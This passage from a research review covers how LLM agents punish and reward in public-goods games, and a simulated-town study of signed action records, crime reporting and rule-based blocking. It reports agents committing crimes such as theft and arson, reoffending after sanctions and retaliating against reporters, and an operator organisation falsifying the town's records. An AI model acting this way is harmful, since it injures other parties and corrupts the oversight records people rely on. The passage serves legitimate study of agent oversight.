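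Models also punish differently from people. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven agents choose each round between a group that could reward and punish individual members and one that could not. Llama-3.3-70B nearly always chose the group with rewards and punishments and contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens, about as much as people do, but it gave out far more rewards than punishments, whereas people mostly punished. The reasoning model o1-mini usually chose the other group and contributed 5.4 tokens. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish lowered the models' contributions slightly, although it raises people's substantially.

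*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) is the most direct test of better attribution. It put ten agents running the same Grok model in a simulated town where they could punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. Some versions of the town kept a signed record of every action. Without enforcement, signing made no clear difference. When agents could report crimes from anywhere, the record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses, and crime was lower in four of five pairs of runs.

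But one agent, instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", committed at least 86% of the crimes in that study. It received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and offenders typically committed their next crime one hour of game time after a sanction. Offenders also targeted the agents that reported them.

The town had no selection, so a sanctioned agent carried on with the same instructions. In a market, a sanction could reduce aggression even if the offender ignored it, as long as owners then copied the offender less. The 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes combined punishment with selection, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that costly punishment helped one model's population keep cooperating.

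Blocking harmful actions removes the need to find the culprit. No crimes took place in the town when its rules blocked every attempt. But blocking works only for harms that someone has defined in advance. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* similarly proves that when contracts can't distinguish all the situations that matter, some loss remains that no common mechanism can remove.

Someone also has to keep the record honestly. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the town and cheat. It let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. A retaliator that trusted this record would have attacked the wrong agents. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in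 ten runs. However, the agents had no way to attack the record system, which two of the researchers had designed.
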